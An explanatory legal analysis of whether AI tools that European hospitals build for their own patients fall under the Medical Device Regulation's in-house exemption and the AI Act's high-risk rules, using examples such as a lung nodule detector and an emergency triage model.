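# Hospital-built AI under the EU medical device exemption and the AI Act

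## What Article 5(5) allows a hospital to build, and on what conditions

A hospital that trains an AI model to read its own patients' scans is making a medical device. In the European Union, a device normally needs a CE mark before doctors may use it in routine care, and the maker of most diagnostic software can apply that mark only after an outside body has examined the product. Article 5(5) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation or MDR, lets a health institution make a device and use it on its own patients without a CE mark if it meets a list of conditions. This rule is usually called the in-house exemption, and the product an in-house device. The EU AI Act separately places duties on whoever provides an AI system. Whether a hospital that relies on the exemption must still meet those duties depends first on what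 the exemption covers.

Article 5(5) has applied in full since 26 May 2021 and remained in force in December 2026. The latest amendments to the MDR, in force since 19 July 2026, concern lists of implantable and class III devices, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados, and do not change Article 5(5). The Commission sent the Council of the European Union a proposal in 2025 that would loosen the exemption, but it is not yet law.

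The main official interpretation of Article 5(5) is *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), where member state representatives agree on guidance under a Commission chair. The guidance has no legal force, and a binding interpretation of the MDR can come only from the EU's Court of Justice. But MDCG wrote it for national authorities as well as hospitals, so an inspector is likely to start from it.

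Suppose a hospital's radiologists and engineers train a neural network on the chest CT scans in its archive. On a new scan, the software marks possible lung nodules, small spots that are sometimes early cancers, and a radiologist reviews the marks and writes the report. The software is a device because its maker intends it for diagnosis. The MDR does not cover general-purpose software such as a word processor, even when a hospital uses it, so Article 5(5) does not apply to it. MDCG also treats a research-only product as outside the MDR until the institution gives it a medical purpose. On that reading, the hospital can run the nodule model on old scans as a research project, and the model becomes a device when the hospital decides that radiologists should use it on patients.

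### The route that the exemption replaces

The CE mark indicates that a device conforms to the MDR, and it lets the device move freely within the Union. Before applying the mark, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, whose demands depend on the device's risk class (I, IIa, IIb or III, from lowest to highest). Manufacturers of most class I devices do the assessment alone. Manufacturers of devices in higher classes need a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines the technical documentation and clinical evidence. It then carries out a surveillance audit at least once a year, and its certificates are valid for at most five years.

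The class of software depends mainly on Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration of someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa, or in IIb if a change in a vital parameter could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I, which OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* describes as a small category in practice. On 17 June 2025, the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced a revision of the official guidance on classifying software. The revision did not change the structure of Rule 11.

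The nodule model is therefore at least class IIa. There is a fair argument for class IIb or III, because doctors may find a cancer too late if the model misses a nodule. In any of these classes, a hospital that wanted a CE mark would have to involve a notified body.

Under the exemption it does not. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, states that a notified body would play no part in the conformity assessment of an in-house device, though a hospital may choose to have its quality system certified to the ISO 13485 standard. A good deal else falls away with the notified body:

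- the EU declaration of conformity and the CE mark
- the unique device identifier and the registration of the device
- the formal clinical evaluation, with its follow-up after launch
- the prescribed systems for post-market surveillance and for reporting incidents
- the duty to hold financial cover against liability claims

The device must still meet the relevant general safety and performance requirements in Annex I. Chapter I of the annex requires a risk management system and a regular weighing of benefit against risk. Chapter II covers design, manufacture and performance, and Chapter III covers the information supplied with the device. The risks include user error, which may be the most serious risk for the nodule model, because a radiologist who has come to trust its marks may look less carefully at a scan without any. In recital 30, the European Parliament and Council justified the lighter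 regime by saying it would still meet the aims of the MDR "in a proportionate manner".

Under Article 5(4), a device that a health institution makes and uses itself counts as "put into service", a phrase that also matters in the AI Act's test for high-risk systems.

### Made and used within one institution

A health institution is an organisation whose primary purpose is to care for or treat patients or to promote public health. This includes hospitals, as well as laboratories and public health institutes that have no direct contact with patients, but not gyms, spas or wellness centres. MDCG notes that national law can affect which organisations qualify. It also says that the same institution must both make and use the device. On that reading, the exemption would not apply if a spin-off company or a separate university trained the nodule model and handed it over to the hospital.

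The MDCG interprets "making" a device broadly, to include building one from parts or from another type of product, combining products into a new device, and modifying an existing device to create a new one. A hospital that downloads an openly available neural network and trains it further on its own scans seems to be making a device in this sense.

Condition (a) of Article 5(5) forbids a hospital from transferring the device to another legal entity. This matters more for software than for a splint or a reagent because software is so easy to copy. MDCG's examples of in-house devices include only one piece of software, "medical device software that is used on site by healthcare professionals". But MDCG also says that use can "either be physical or, for instance for medical device software, remote", as long as the institution does not make the device available to another legal entity. A radiologist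 can therefore open the nodule model from home over the hospital's network. But an app that patients can use away from the hospital, for example to enter data that a clinician uses later, is not an in-house device in MDCG's view.

A neighbouring hospital may use the model under the exemption only if it belongs to the same legal entity. If anyone outside the entity uses the device at any point in its life, MDCG writes, "it cannot be in-house". Several hospitals can be a single legal entity if one organiser runs them with the same organisational number, quality system and healthcare strategy, and the model may then serve them all. One hospital can also house several legal entities, in which case the model may have to stay within one of them. National authorities can clarify what counts as a legal entity under their own law.

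MDCG does not regard a written protocol as a device, even if it describes how to make an in-house device. A hospital may therefore share its instructions for training a model, and a neighbouring hospital may use them to build its own model under its own exemption. Sending the trained weights (the numbers the model learned in training) looks much more like transferring the device, although MDCG does not discuss this case.

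The hospital that made the device may also share its results with other hospitals, provided it interprets them itself. But Article 6(2) restricts arrangements in which a neighbouring hospital sends its scans over and gets a report back. A device used in a commercial activity to offer diagnosis at a distance, for payment or free of charge, must comply with the MDR. Under Article 6(3), an authority may then ask for a copy of the EU declaration of conformity, which an in-house device does not have. An informal second opinion between colleagues is probably safe, but a hospital that sold remote readings made with its nodule model would have a weak case for relying on the exemption.

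### Why the hospital cannot simply buy

Condition (c) requires the hospital to justify in its documentation that no equivalent device on the market meets the specific needs of its target patients, or that none meets them "at the appropriate level of performance". This is probably the hardest condition for a scan-reading model to satisfy, because the hospital has to account for every equivalent product that vendors sell.

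MDCG describes a target patient group as patients who share a disease, condition or other characteristic and who could benefit from the device. Their specific need may be for a particular device or for a stated level of performance. MDCG judges equivalence by the technical, biological and clinical criteria in Annex XIV of the MDR. The technical criteria include design, conditions of use, principles of operation and critical performance. The clinical criteria include the disease and its severity, the site in the body, the population and the kind of user. The biological criteria concern materials in contact with the body and matter little for software. MDCG takes the market to be that for CE-marked devices in the hospital's own member state, and it considers a device available if the hospital has access to it under EU, national and local rules.

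Suppose two vendors already sell CE-marked nodule detectors for adult chest CT. If the hospital's patients are ordinary adults, its justification for building its own detector is weak. The hospital could argue that its model finds more nodules on its own scanners, since a level of performance can count as a need. But it would need data showing that the difference matters to patients, presumably from running the vendors' products on the same scans.

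A hospital has a much better case for building a model for children. MDCG's examples of a specific need include a hospital that treats children when the CE-marked devices target only adults and the relevant values differ significantly between the two groups. MDCG excludes devices that an institution makes "purely for economic motives/financial interests, without clinically relevant reasons", so a hospital that builds its own detector only to avoid a licence fee is outside the exemption.

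The hospital should search the market before it first makes the device, using sources such as the European device database EUDAMED, manufacturers and scientific conferences, and should repeat the search regularly. If a vendor brings out a similar product a year after the nodule model goes live, the original justification remains valid for the time when the hospital began, but the hospital should review it. If the new product is at least equivalent and meets the patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance, then in MDCG's view "a transition process towards the usage of the CE marked device should start". MDCG gives no deadline for completing the transition, but a hospital could spend two years on a model and have to start retiring it soon afterwards.

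The sentence about transition is only guidance, and Article 5(5) has no rule on products that reach the market later. But condition (c) uses the present tense ("justifies"), so an authority could well read it as a continuing duty.

### Quality system, records and public declaration

Condition (b) requires the hospital to make and use the device under an appropriate quality management system, a set of documented procedures and responsibilities. MDCG suggests using Article 10(9), which lists what commercial manufacturers' systems must cover, as a guide. The list includes management responsibility, supplier control, risk management, product development, monitoring and corrective action. The system may cover the whole hospital or only the parts that make, modify and use the device. For the nodule model, those parts would be the radiology department and whoever trains and maintains the software.

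Condition (f) concerns documentation. The hospital has to describe the manufacturing facility, the manufacturing process, the design, the performance data and the intended purpose in enough detail for the authority to check the device against Annex I. The vocabulary suits a workshop better than a server room, and although MDCG mentions software development in passing, it gives no advice specific to machine learning. A sensible translation for the nodule model would include:

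- the computing environment in which the hospital trains and runs it
- where the training scans came from and who labelled them
- the design of the network and the version in use
- test results on scans that played no part in the training
- the patients and the scanners for which the hospital intends it

The hospital no longer needs a formal clinical evaluation, but this file still needs evidence that the model works, because MDCG expects clinical performance data where applicable. Condition (g) requires the hospital to make the device according to the file, so the version running in the reading room must match the one documented there. MDCG also expects hospitals to evaluate and document critical changes, which would presumably include retraining the network on new scans.

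The public sees much less of this. Under condition (e) the hospital publishes a declaration with its name and address, the details that identify the device, and a statement that the device meets Annex I. The hospital may declare that the device does not fully meet some requirement, if it says which one and gives its reasons. MDCG's template also has columns for intended purpose and risk class, so a hospital that follows it has to apply Rule 11 after all.

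Under condition (d), the authority can also request information on the use of the device and a justification of its manufacture, modification and use. MDCG's examples of what it may request include the expected benefit and, once the device is in routine use, performance outcomes, incidents, complaints and corrective actions. A hospital can answer such a request only if it has tracked how the device performs. Condition (h) requires this anyway, since the hospital must review the experience from clinical use and take all necessary corrective action. Radiologists would have to log the model's missed nodules and false alarms, and someone would have to check whether the figures get worse after, say, the hospital buys a new scanner. Whether the hospital must also report incidents to the authority depends on national law.

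Finally, Article 5(5) does not apply to devices made "on an industrial scale", which the MDR does not define. MDCG distinguishes it from mass production and recommends a case-by-case judgement that weighs the volume of production, commercial aspects and the manufacturing process. A hospital should not make more devices than it estimates it will need. This limit is hard to apply to software, which a hospital can install on forty workstations in an afternoon. Counting scans is probably no better, since MDCG says of laboratory tests that analysing a large number of specimens does not automatically make production industrial. Commercial aspects seem more likely to decide the matter, and a hospital that sold copies of its model would break the rule against transfer in any case.

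### Altering a tool that already has a CE mark

Instead of training its own model, the hospital might buy the adult nodule detector and use it on children. MDCG says that Article 5(5) applies when a health institution changes the intended purpose of a CE-marked device for its own use. The hospital must then meet all the article's conditions for that use, including the search for an equivalent device. An individual radiologist who uses the product outside its intended purpose does not trigger the article, though national rules may apply.

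Modifying a bought product to create a new device also counts as manufacture. Retraining the vendor's network on children's scans would very likely qualify. Moving a sensitivity threshold within the range that the vendor's instructions allow presumably would not, because the product and its purpose stay as the vendor certified them. MDCG does not specify where between these two cases modification becomes manufacture. The hospital also needs documentation of the design and the performance data, which the vendor may not be willing to share.

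### Laboratory software and national additions

A model that analyses microscope slides of tissue comes under a different law, Regulation (EU) 2017/746 (IVDR), which covers devices for examining specimens from the human body. Its Article 5(5) sets much the same conditions, but also requires the laboratory to comply with EN ISO 15189, a quality standard for medical laboratories, or with national provisions. MDCG warns that the standard alone is not enough because it does not cover the manufacture of devices. Detailed documentation of manufacture and design is compulsory only for class D, the highest risk class, unless national law extends the requirement to other classes.

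The dates also differ. According to *IVDR transitional provisions*, a page by the Irish regulator HPRA, Annex I has applied to in-house laboratory devices since 26 May 2022 and most of the other conditions since 26 May 2024. The duty to justify the lack of an equivalent product will not apply until 31 December 2030, because the European Parliament and Council's binding *Regulation (EU) 2024/1860* (2024) postponed it from 26 May 2028. In December 2026, a hospital laboratory can therefore build a slide-reading model without explaining why it did not buy one, but a radiology department that builds its own model must give that explanation.

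Article 5(5) of the MDR also lets member states demand further information, restrict particular types of in-house device and inspect the hospitals. In Ireland, the Minister for Health's *Medical Devices (Registration) Regulations 2021* (2021) require an institution that makes in-house devices to give the regulator its name and address and, on request, information about the device. On its page *Health institutions manufacturing and using in-house devices*, the regulator, HPRA, tells institutions to notify it of device details too. In Spain, hospitals must report the start of in-house manufacture to the medicines agency and send it the Article 5(5) declaration, according to the preamble of the Ministerio de Sanidad's *Real Decreto 192/2023* (2023).

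Belgium also requires institutions to declare the activity. For *Action thématique logiciels in-house* (2023), inspectors from AFMPS, the Belgian medicines and medical devices agency, visited eight randomly selected hospitals, two of them university hospitals. Three wrote their own software, mostly for administration, billing, archiving or internal communication. Software for these purposes is not a medical device. One hospital had built a device, a module in the electronic patient record that used the record and current vital signs to assign each intensive care patient a risk class. The hospitals knew little or nothing about the conditions in Article 5(5) and had little expertise in judging whether software is a medical device.

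Eight hospitals are a small sample, and the report dates from November 2023. But the hospitals told the inspectors that they were interested in building such software in future, and the agency concluded that it should add the subject to its inspections. Belgian institutions must now publish their declarations through the AFMPS web portal, with one notification for each type of device. If a tool fails the conditions on transfer or equivalence, the agency's position is that the hospital is an ordinary manufacturer, the whole of the MDR applies, and the software must usually go to a notified body.

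## Whether an in-house AI device is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has no counterpart to Article 5(5) of the MDR. Article 2 of the Act excludes military systems, systems that serve only scientific research, and people who use AI for purely personal purposes, among others, but it does not exclude hospitals or the devices they make for themselves. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without adding such an exclusion, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act therefore applies to a hospital that builds an AI device, and most of the hospital's obligations depend on whether the device is high-risk.

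### The hospital as provider

A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A hospital that uses its lung nodule model only in-house does not place it on the market. But under Article 3(11), supplying a system "for own use" also counts as putting it into service, so the hospital becomes the model's provider once it gives the model to its own radiologists for use on patients. The hospital is also the deployer, because its staff use the model under its authority.

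An internal tool's lack of a brand is a weak argument that nobody put it into service under a name, since the hospital must publish a declaration for an in-house device, and that declaration includes the hospital's name.

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes into service, so the hospital can train the model and test it on archived scans without having to comply with the Act. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as trials on current patients. The Act also exempts some systems released under open-source licences. A hospital that started from an openly licensed network would have to release its own model to benefit, and the MDR's ban on transferring an in-house device probably prevents that.

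The heavy duties listed in Article 16 apply only to providers of high-risk systems. These providers must manage risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, check their training and test data for bias, and build in automatic logging and human oversight. They also need a quality management system covering at least thirteen prescribed aspects, and must put the AI system through a conformity assessment. A hospital that meets Article 5(5) already does some but not all of this work, and no outside body has to approve the result.

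### The two conditions in Article 6(1)

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

- It is a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I of the AI Act, or a safety component of such a product.
- That law requires a third party to assess the product's conformity before it goes on the market or into service.

Annex I of the AI Act lists both the MDR and the IVDR. (The MDR has its own Annex I, which contains the general safety and performance requirements.) A system that is not high-risk under Article 6(1) can still be high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act because of its use.

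The nodule model meets the product condition because it is itself a medical device and remains under the MDR. The exemption does not take it out of the MDR, because the relevant safety and performance requirements still apply to it. The July 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component, but that does not help the hospital, since the model is the product itself.

The model does not meet the condition on third-party assessment. Article 52 of the MDR normally requires the manufacturer of a class IIa, IIb or III device to involve a notified body, even if the manufacturer only puts the device into service and never markets it. But Article 5(5) exempts the model from every requirement of the MDR except the relevant ones in Annex I, so Article 52 does not apply and nothing else in the MDR requires a notified body to assess the model.

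If the hospital sold the same software with the same weights, it would need a notified body and the software would be high-risk. A nodule the model misses is just as dangerous to the patient when the hospital wrote the code. But Article 6(1) identifies dangerous products indirectly, by whether product law requires an outside assessment, and the MDR does not require one for in-house devices.

### The official guidance and how it came about

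MDCG (2025) reached the same conclusion in a set of questions and answers on how the MDR, the IVDR and the AI Act fit together. It issued them in June 2025 jointly with the Artificial Intelligence Board, the equivalent body of member state representatives for the AI Act, so the document has two numbers, MDCG 2025-6 and AIB 2025-1. It contains a table of device types. These are the rows that matter for software:

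| Type of device | Notified body involved? | Conditions of Article 6(1) met? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I (not sterile, measuring or reusable surgical) | No | No |
| MDR class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A (not sterile) | No | No |
| IVDR class B, C or D | Yes | Yes |
| In-house device under Article 5(5) | No | No |

A later answer explains that in-house devices are not high-risk because they are not subject to third-party assessment, "provided that the conditions of Article 5(5) are met". MDCG adds that other obligations under the AI Act still apply, and that the two bodies will issue further guidance on appropriate requirements for in-house AI because of its "inherent possible risks".

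The table also has a note on in-house devices. *MDCG published new guidance on the interplay between the MDR & IVDR*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, paraphrases it as meaning that these devices are not high-risk unless a notified body has assessed them. The condition in the Act is slightly different, because it depends on whether the law requires an assessment, not on whether one took place. This difference probably doesn't affect a hospital that has voluntarily had its quality system certified to ISO 13485. The certifier may also be a notified body, but the certificate is not a conformity assessment of the device under the MDR.

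The row for in-house devices was added late. A working draft of 16 May 2025, *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR)*, does not include it and instead has two competing answers near the end. The first still describes in-house systems as "high-risk", although it concludes that they do not meet the condition on third-party assessment. Under that answer, the hospital must comply with "the other obligations under the AIA", which a cautious lawyer could have read as the whole list in Article 16. The second answer is close to the published one. In a comment, an official in the Commission's health department leaves the choice to the next meeting, and someone else suggests settling the matter in the answer on classification, because in-house AI "would fall in the non high-risk bucket".

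The drafters thus seem to have disagreed more about the wording than the result, since neither answer finds that an in-house device meets both conditions. The draft applies the same logic to custom-made devices, which a manufacturer makes for one patient, and treats them as high-risk only if they are in class III and therefore need third-party assessment. The published version omits the question on custom-made devices, but the draft suggests that hospitals were not given special treatment.

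The published answers, like MDCG's guidance on the exemption, are not binding, but the national authorities that enforce the two laws are likely to use them as a starting point.

### The case for treating in-house devices as high-risk

The opposing argument is respectable, and the best material for it comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May 2026. The part on regulated products does not mention in-house medical devices, but it discusses manufacturers who can avoid a notified body.

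For some products, such as certain toys and machinery, EU law lets the manufacturer check conformity itself if it applies harmonised standards, which are official technical standards, that cover all the relevant health and safety requirements. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. In the European Commission's view, an AI toy in this position is high-risk whichever route the manufacturer takes. Being able to choose the procedure does not give the manufacturer "discretion" over the risk classification, which depends on whether the product is subject to "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" before it can lawfully go on the market or into service.

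The same argument can be extended to hospitals. The MDR puts software like the nodule model in class IIa or higher, and the exemption does not change its class. On this view, a hospital that relies on Article 5(5) instead of seeking a CE mark has only chosen a lighter procedure and, like the toymaker, should not escape the high-risk category. The purpose of the AI Act supports this view, since the Act is meant to protect people from harmful AI, and patients also need that protection when a hospital builds its own tools.

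The exemption, however, is probably not a choice of procedure in this sense. The toymaker who forgoes a notified body still carries out a conformity assessment, with the mandatory standards taking the notified body's place, whereas a hospital under Article 5(5) carries out none. The hospital must also first show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It does have some choice, since it could always apply for a CE mark, but it would be choosing between two legal regimes rather than two procedures in the same one.

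The phrase about enhanced scrutiny also gives the contrary reading little support. The scrutiny has to come before the device goes into service, and Article 5(5) provides for no approval at that stage. The hospital writes its own file and publishes its own declaration, and an authority may ask questions later. Some countries require a notification, which is not an assessment.

The argument is slightly stronger for laboratory devices, because the quality standard for laboratories, EN ISO 15189, somewhat resembles the toymaker's mandatory standards. But MDCG (2023) pointed out a gap in how EN ISO 15189 covers manufacture, so the standard can hardly replace a notified body's examination of a device.

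The better reading is therefore that an in-house device is not high-risk under Article 6(1). The wording of the Act supports this, as does the only official guidance that addresses the question directly. A hospital should still record its reasoning, because the Commission's final guidelines could take a different view. MDCG issued its own answers without prejudice to whatever the Commission adopts, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's guidelines even though they are not binding. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026), the consultation on the guidelines ran until 23 July 2026 and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have published one by early December. Most of the doubt would be removed if the final version addressed Article 5(5).

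### A certified product that the hospital has altered

The hardest case is a device adapted from someone else's high-risk system. For example, if a hospital buys a CE-marked nodule detector for adults and retrains it for children, this can count as making a new in-house device under the MDR, with no notified body involved.

Under the AI Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it alters the system's intended purpose or affects its compliance. Moving a system from adults to children would presumably qualify. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that has already had a conformity assessment needs a new one after a substantial modification, even if only the current deployer keeps using it.

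The two laws then seem to lead to different results. The hospital can argue that the retrained detector is a new product that does not need a notified body's assessment under the MDR, so there is no longer a high-risk system to reassess. That is probably right if the device meets Article 5(5). But an authority could argue that the detector is still high-risk because a notified body assessed the original product, or because of the note to MDCG's table. MDCG's answers on modification do not cover in-house devices. A hospital that trains its own model from the start avoids this problem.

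### When the high-risk duties begin

Even for systems that are plainly high-risk, the main duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It is binding, and it has been in force since 27 July 2026 according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent website's list of the changes. The duties now begin on these dates:

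- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use in Annex III, instead of 2 August 2026
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through a product law in Annex I, including the MDR and IVDR, instead of 2 August 2027

MDCG's June 2025 answers still use the old date of 2 August 2027, so a hospital that relies on them has to substitute the current date.

The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out only in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

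The regulation also moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B to avoid overlapping rules, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, but left medical devices in Section A. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, while only a handful of its articles apply to products under those in Section B. The Commission has proposed moving medical devices to Section B as well, in the revision of the MDR and IVDR, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected to become the main forum for the issue.

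The new Article 2(13) offers narrower relief for the laws that remain in Section A. The Commission can limit a particular duty in the AI Act if a product law already protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as that duty does. It must adopt the delegated acts that specify these cases by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties begin.

This relief applies only to high-risk systems, so a hospital that meets Article 5(5) does not need it. Even if the contrary reading prevailed and in-house devices were high-risk, the relief might not help much. The Commission would presumably justify dropping an AI Act duty by pointing to an equivalent duty in the MDR, and many of those MDR duties do not apply to in-house devices.

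### If the hospital loses the exemption

The analysis so far depends on the hospital meeting all the conditions of Article 5(5). If it fails one, the full MDR applies and a notified body must assess the nodule model, which also makes the model high-risk under the AI Act.

A hospital could lose the exemption, and its AI system could become high-risk, without any change to the software. The hospital might give a copy to a neighbouring hospital that is a separate legal entity, or a vendor might release an equivalent product that serves the same patients just as well. Strictly, failing to publish the declaration would also be enough, since the exemption depends on all the conditions. It would be odd for such a small omission to turn a low-burden AI system into a high-risk one, and an authority would probably give the hospital time to correct it, but the text does not distinguish between small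 failures and large ones.

In December 2026, the immediate problem would be the MDR, because the hospital would be using a device without the required CE mark. Complying with the AI Act would not fix this. From 2 August 2028, the hospital would also have to meet the provider duties for high-risk systems.

Older systems may have some protection. In its 2025 answers, MDCG assumed that a device already in service when the high-risk duties begin would come under them only after a significant change in its design. If that assumption also holds for the new date, a model that went into service in 2027 might stay free of those duties after losing the exemption, at least until the hospital retrained it. This protection is limited, because MDCG did not consider devices that lose the exemption later, and the hospital would still need a notified body under the MDR.

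Losing the exemption does not always make a device high-risk. Class I software would normally not meet the condition on third-party assessment, though few diagnostic tools are in that class. Laboratories do not have to justify the lack of an equivalent product until the end of 2030, so a new commercial slide reader cannot end a laboratory's exemption before then. Radiology departments have no such delay, and a new commercial nodule detector could end their exemption now.

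## AI Act duties that remain, worked through on hospital-built tools

An in-house device that is not high-risk under Article 6(1) still comes under the AI Act. A few of the Act's rules apply to AI systems at any level of risk, and Annex III classifies some systems as high-risk because of how they are used. The hospital's remaining duties therefore vary widely between tools.

### Three prototypes from German hospitals

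Schönfelder, Eberlein-Gonska and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation*, set out a framework called EURAID (European Responsible AI Development) for hospitals that build their own AI. It grew partly out of four workshops. Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health initiated three of them in 2024 and 2025, with 25, 24 and 17 participants, and a digital health centre in Dresden held the fourth, with five. Clinicians, hospital managers, insurers, union representatives and developers were among those involved, and they spent four months agreeing on the text. EURAID is thus a consensus among experts, and nobody has yet shown that tools built this way work better. It has six steps:

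1. Involve everyone concerned, from the management board to staff representatives, and put one "AI-System Owner" in charge.
2. Agree on the goals and write down the tool's intended purpose.
3. Build the tool in-house.
4. Test it on data that played no part in training, and then in the clinic without affecting patients.
5. Train the staff.
6. Put the tool into use, monitor it and eventually retire it.

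The second step matters most for the AI Act because a system's classification depends largely on its intended purpose. The European Commission warns in its draft guidelines of May 2026 that if a provider describes a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include those uses.

Schönfelder and colleagues illustrate the framework with three tools:

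| Tool | What it does | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | A language model drafts the discharge letter from data in the hospital's information system | Doctors |
| Bedside voice assistant | Language models on a bedside device answer spoken questions about medication times and appointments, and translate | Patients, especially those with poor sight, limited mobility or a language barrier |
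| Nursing risk model | Software combines nursing assessments, progress notes and patients' own reports to warn of falls, pressure ulcers and malnutrition | Nurses |

All three are prototypes from SmartHospital.NRW, a research project funded by the state of North Rhine-Westphalia that excluded clinical testing. They show what hospitals want to build, but not how a hospital runs AI under Article 5(5) from day to day. Schönfelder and colleagues give no figures for the prototypes' cost, staffing or accuracy, but they concede that small hospitals would have to give several of the framework's roles to the same person.

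### The nursing risk model in routine use

Of the three tools, only the nursing risk model looks clearly like a medical device, since its purpose is to predict and prevent harm to individual patients. Suppose a hospital finishes it, meets the conditions of Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation and gives it to its nurses. The model is not high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, and predicting pressure ulcers on a ward is not one of the uses in Annex III. That leaves Articles 4, 5 and 50 of the Act.

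Article 5 prohibits certain practices, and MDCG confirms that it applies whatever the class of the device. The nursing model as described is far from breaching Article 5, but a careless extension could breach it. The model uses transcripts of nurses' spoken assessments. If someone added a feature that inferred the nurses' frustration from their voices, the hospital would be running emotion recognition in a workplace, which Article 5 allows only for medical or safety reasons. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a system that uses hidden cues to make patients take their medication. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

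Article 4 originally obliged providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. The July 2026 amendments changed the wording, so a hospital should rely on the amended text and not on MDCG's 2025 answers, which give the old version. The hospital will have to train the nurses anyway, because Annex I of the MDR requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error, taking into account users' knowledge and training. A nurse who sees a low fall score needs to know that the model works from the record and cannot account for a dizzy spell that nobody wrote down. Such training seems to be uncommon, since Schönfelder and colleagues cite a finding that only 24% of healthcare institutions offer AI training.

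Article 50's transparency duties depend on what a system does. People who interact directly with an AI system must be able to tell that they are doing so, unless it is obvious. The nursing model shows scores to trained staff, so this duty adds little. It matters more for the bedside assistant, because a patient with poor sight may well mistake its voice for a person's. Providers must also mark synthetic content as machine-made, and Dennstädt and colleagues count AI-generated reports as such content. Tools that merely assist with standard editing are exempt from this marking duty, but software that drafts a whole discharge letter probably does more than that. The hospital therefore has more to do under Article 50 for the two tools that are probably not medical devices than for the one that is.

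The nursing model could also become high-risk if the hospital put it to a new use. Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential public services. The European Commission's draft examples include a system that allocates limited home-care hours among eligible people. If the hospital used the model's risk scores to rank patients being discharged for home care on a municipality's behalf, that use would be close to the Commission's example. For preventive care, the Commission places a system that only identifies people who need it outside point 5(a), but treats one that also evaluates who is eligible for a mammogram as high-risk.

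### A triage model in the emergency department

Suppose an emergency department trains a model on its past visits. For each new patient, the model takes the age, complaint and vital signs and proposes an urgency level, which a triage nurse confirms or changes. The model is a medical device because it assesses the patient's condition, and the hospital meets the conditions of Article 5(5).

Point 5(d) of Annex III lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, whether or not a notified body is involved. In the European Commission's view, human involvement does not affect whether a system falls within Annex III, so a triage tool is still covered when a nurse makes the final decision. Human oversight is a safeguard that high-risk systems must have anyway.

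But the official documents are inconsistent about a triage tool that is a medical device but falls outside Article 6(1). On one reading, the tool is not high-risk. MDCG says that in-house AI devices are not high-risk and makes no exception for triage. It also says that triage tools that are medical devices should follow the Article 6(1) procedure, and that where Annexes I and III both apply, Annex I alone should prevail. One paragraph of the Commission's draft can also support this reading, since it applies Annex III to triage systems "that do not constitute medical devices". Device law alone would then govern triage devices, and if it requires no outside assessment of an in-house device, the high-risk rules would not apply.

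On the opposite reading, the model is high-risk under Annex III. Article 6(2) makes the systems in Annex III high-risk in addition to those under Article 6(1), and point 5(d) has no exception for medical devices. According to another paragraph of the European Commission's draft, a device used for triage is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets the conditions there, and under Annex III if it does not. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) goes further and treats the two routes as concurrent, so a commercial triage device would be high-risk under both.

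The case for treating the model as high-risk is stronger. MDCG's rule that Annex I prevails is meant for systems that meet the conditions of both annexes, and an in-house device does not meet those of Article 6(1). Its answer on in-house devices relies entirely on the absence of a notified body, which is irrelevant to Annex III. MDCG also describes the procedure for a medical device that is high-risk under Article 6(2), so it evidently thought this possible. The Commission's draft expressly treats a system that ranks emergency patients without any clinical assessment as high-risk, and it would be strange if a hospital could avoid that category by adding a clinical assessment.

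The draft could still change, but a hospital building a triage model should plan for the high-risk duties. As provider, it would have to meet the Article 16 duties, such as risk management, checks for bias and a conformity assessment. The Finnish medicines agency, Fimea, also lists technical documentation, protection against attacks and model manipulation, an EU declaration of conformity, a CE mark and system registration.

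The hospital would carry out the conformity assessment in Annex VI of the AI Act, known as internal control. It would check its own quality system, documentation and development process against the Act, without a notified body. The AI Act would also require it to put a CE mark on the triage model, even though Article 5(5) of the MDR lets it use the same model without one.

As deployer, the hospital would have to monitor the model's performance, keep its logs, report serious incidents and assign oversight to staff with the competence and authority to overrule it. It would also have to tell patients that it is using a high-risk system on them, according to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* (Agkatsev, Templeton and colleagues, 2026).

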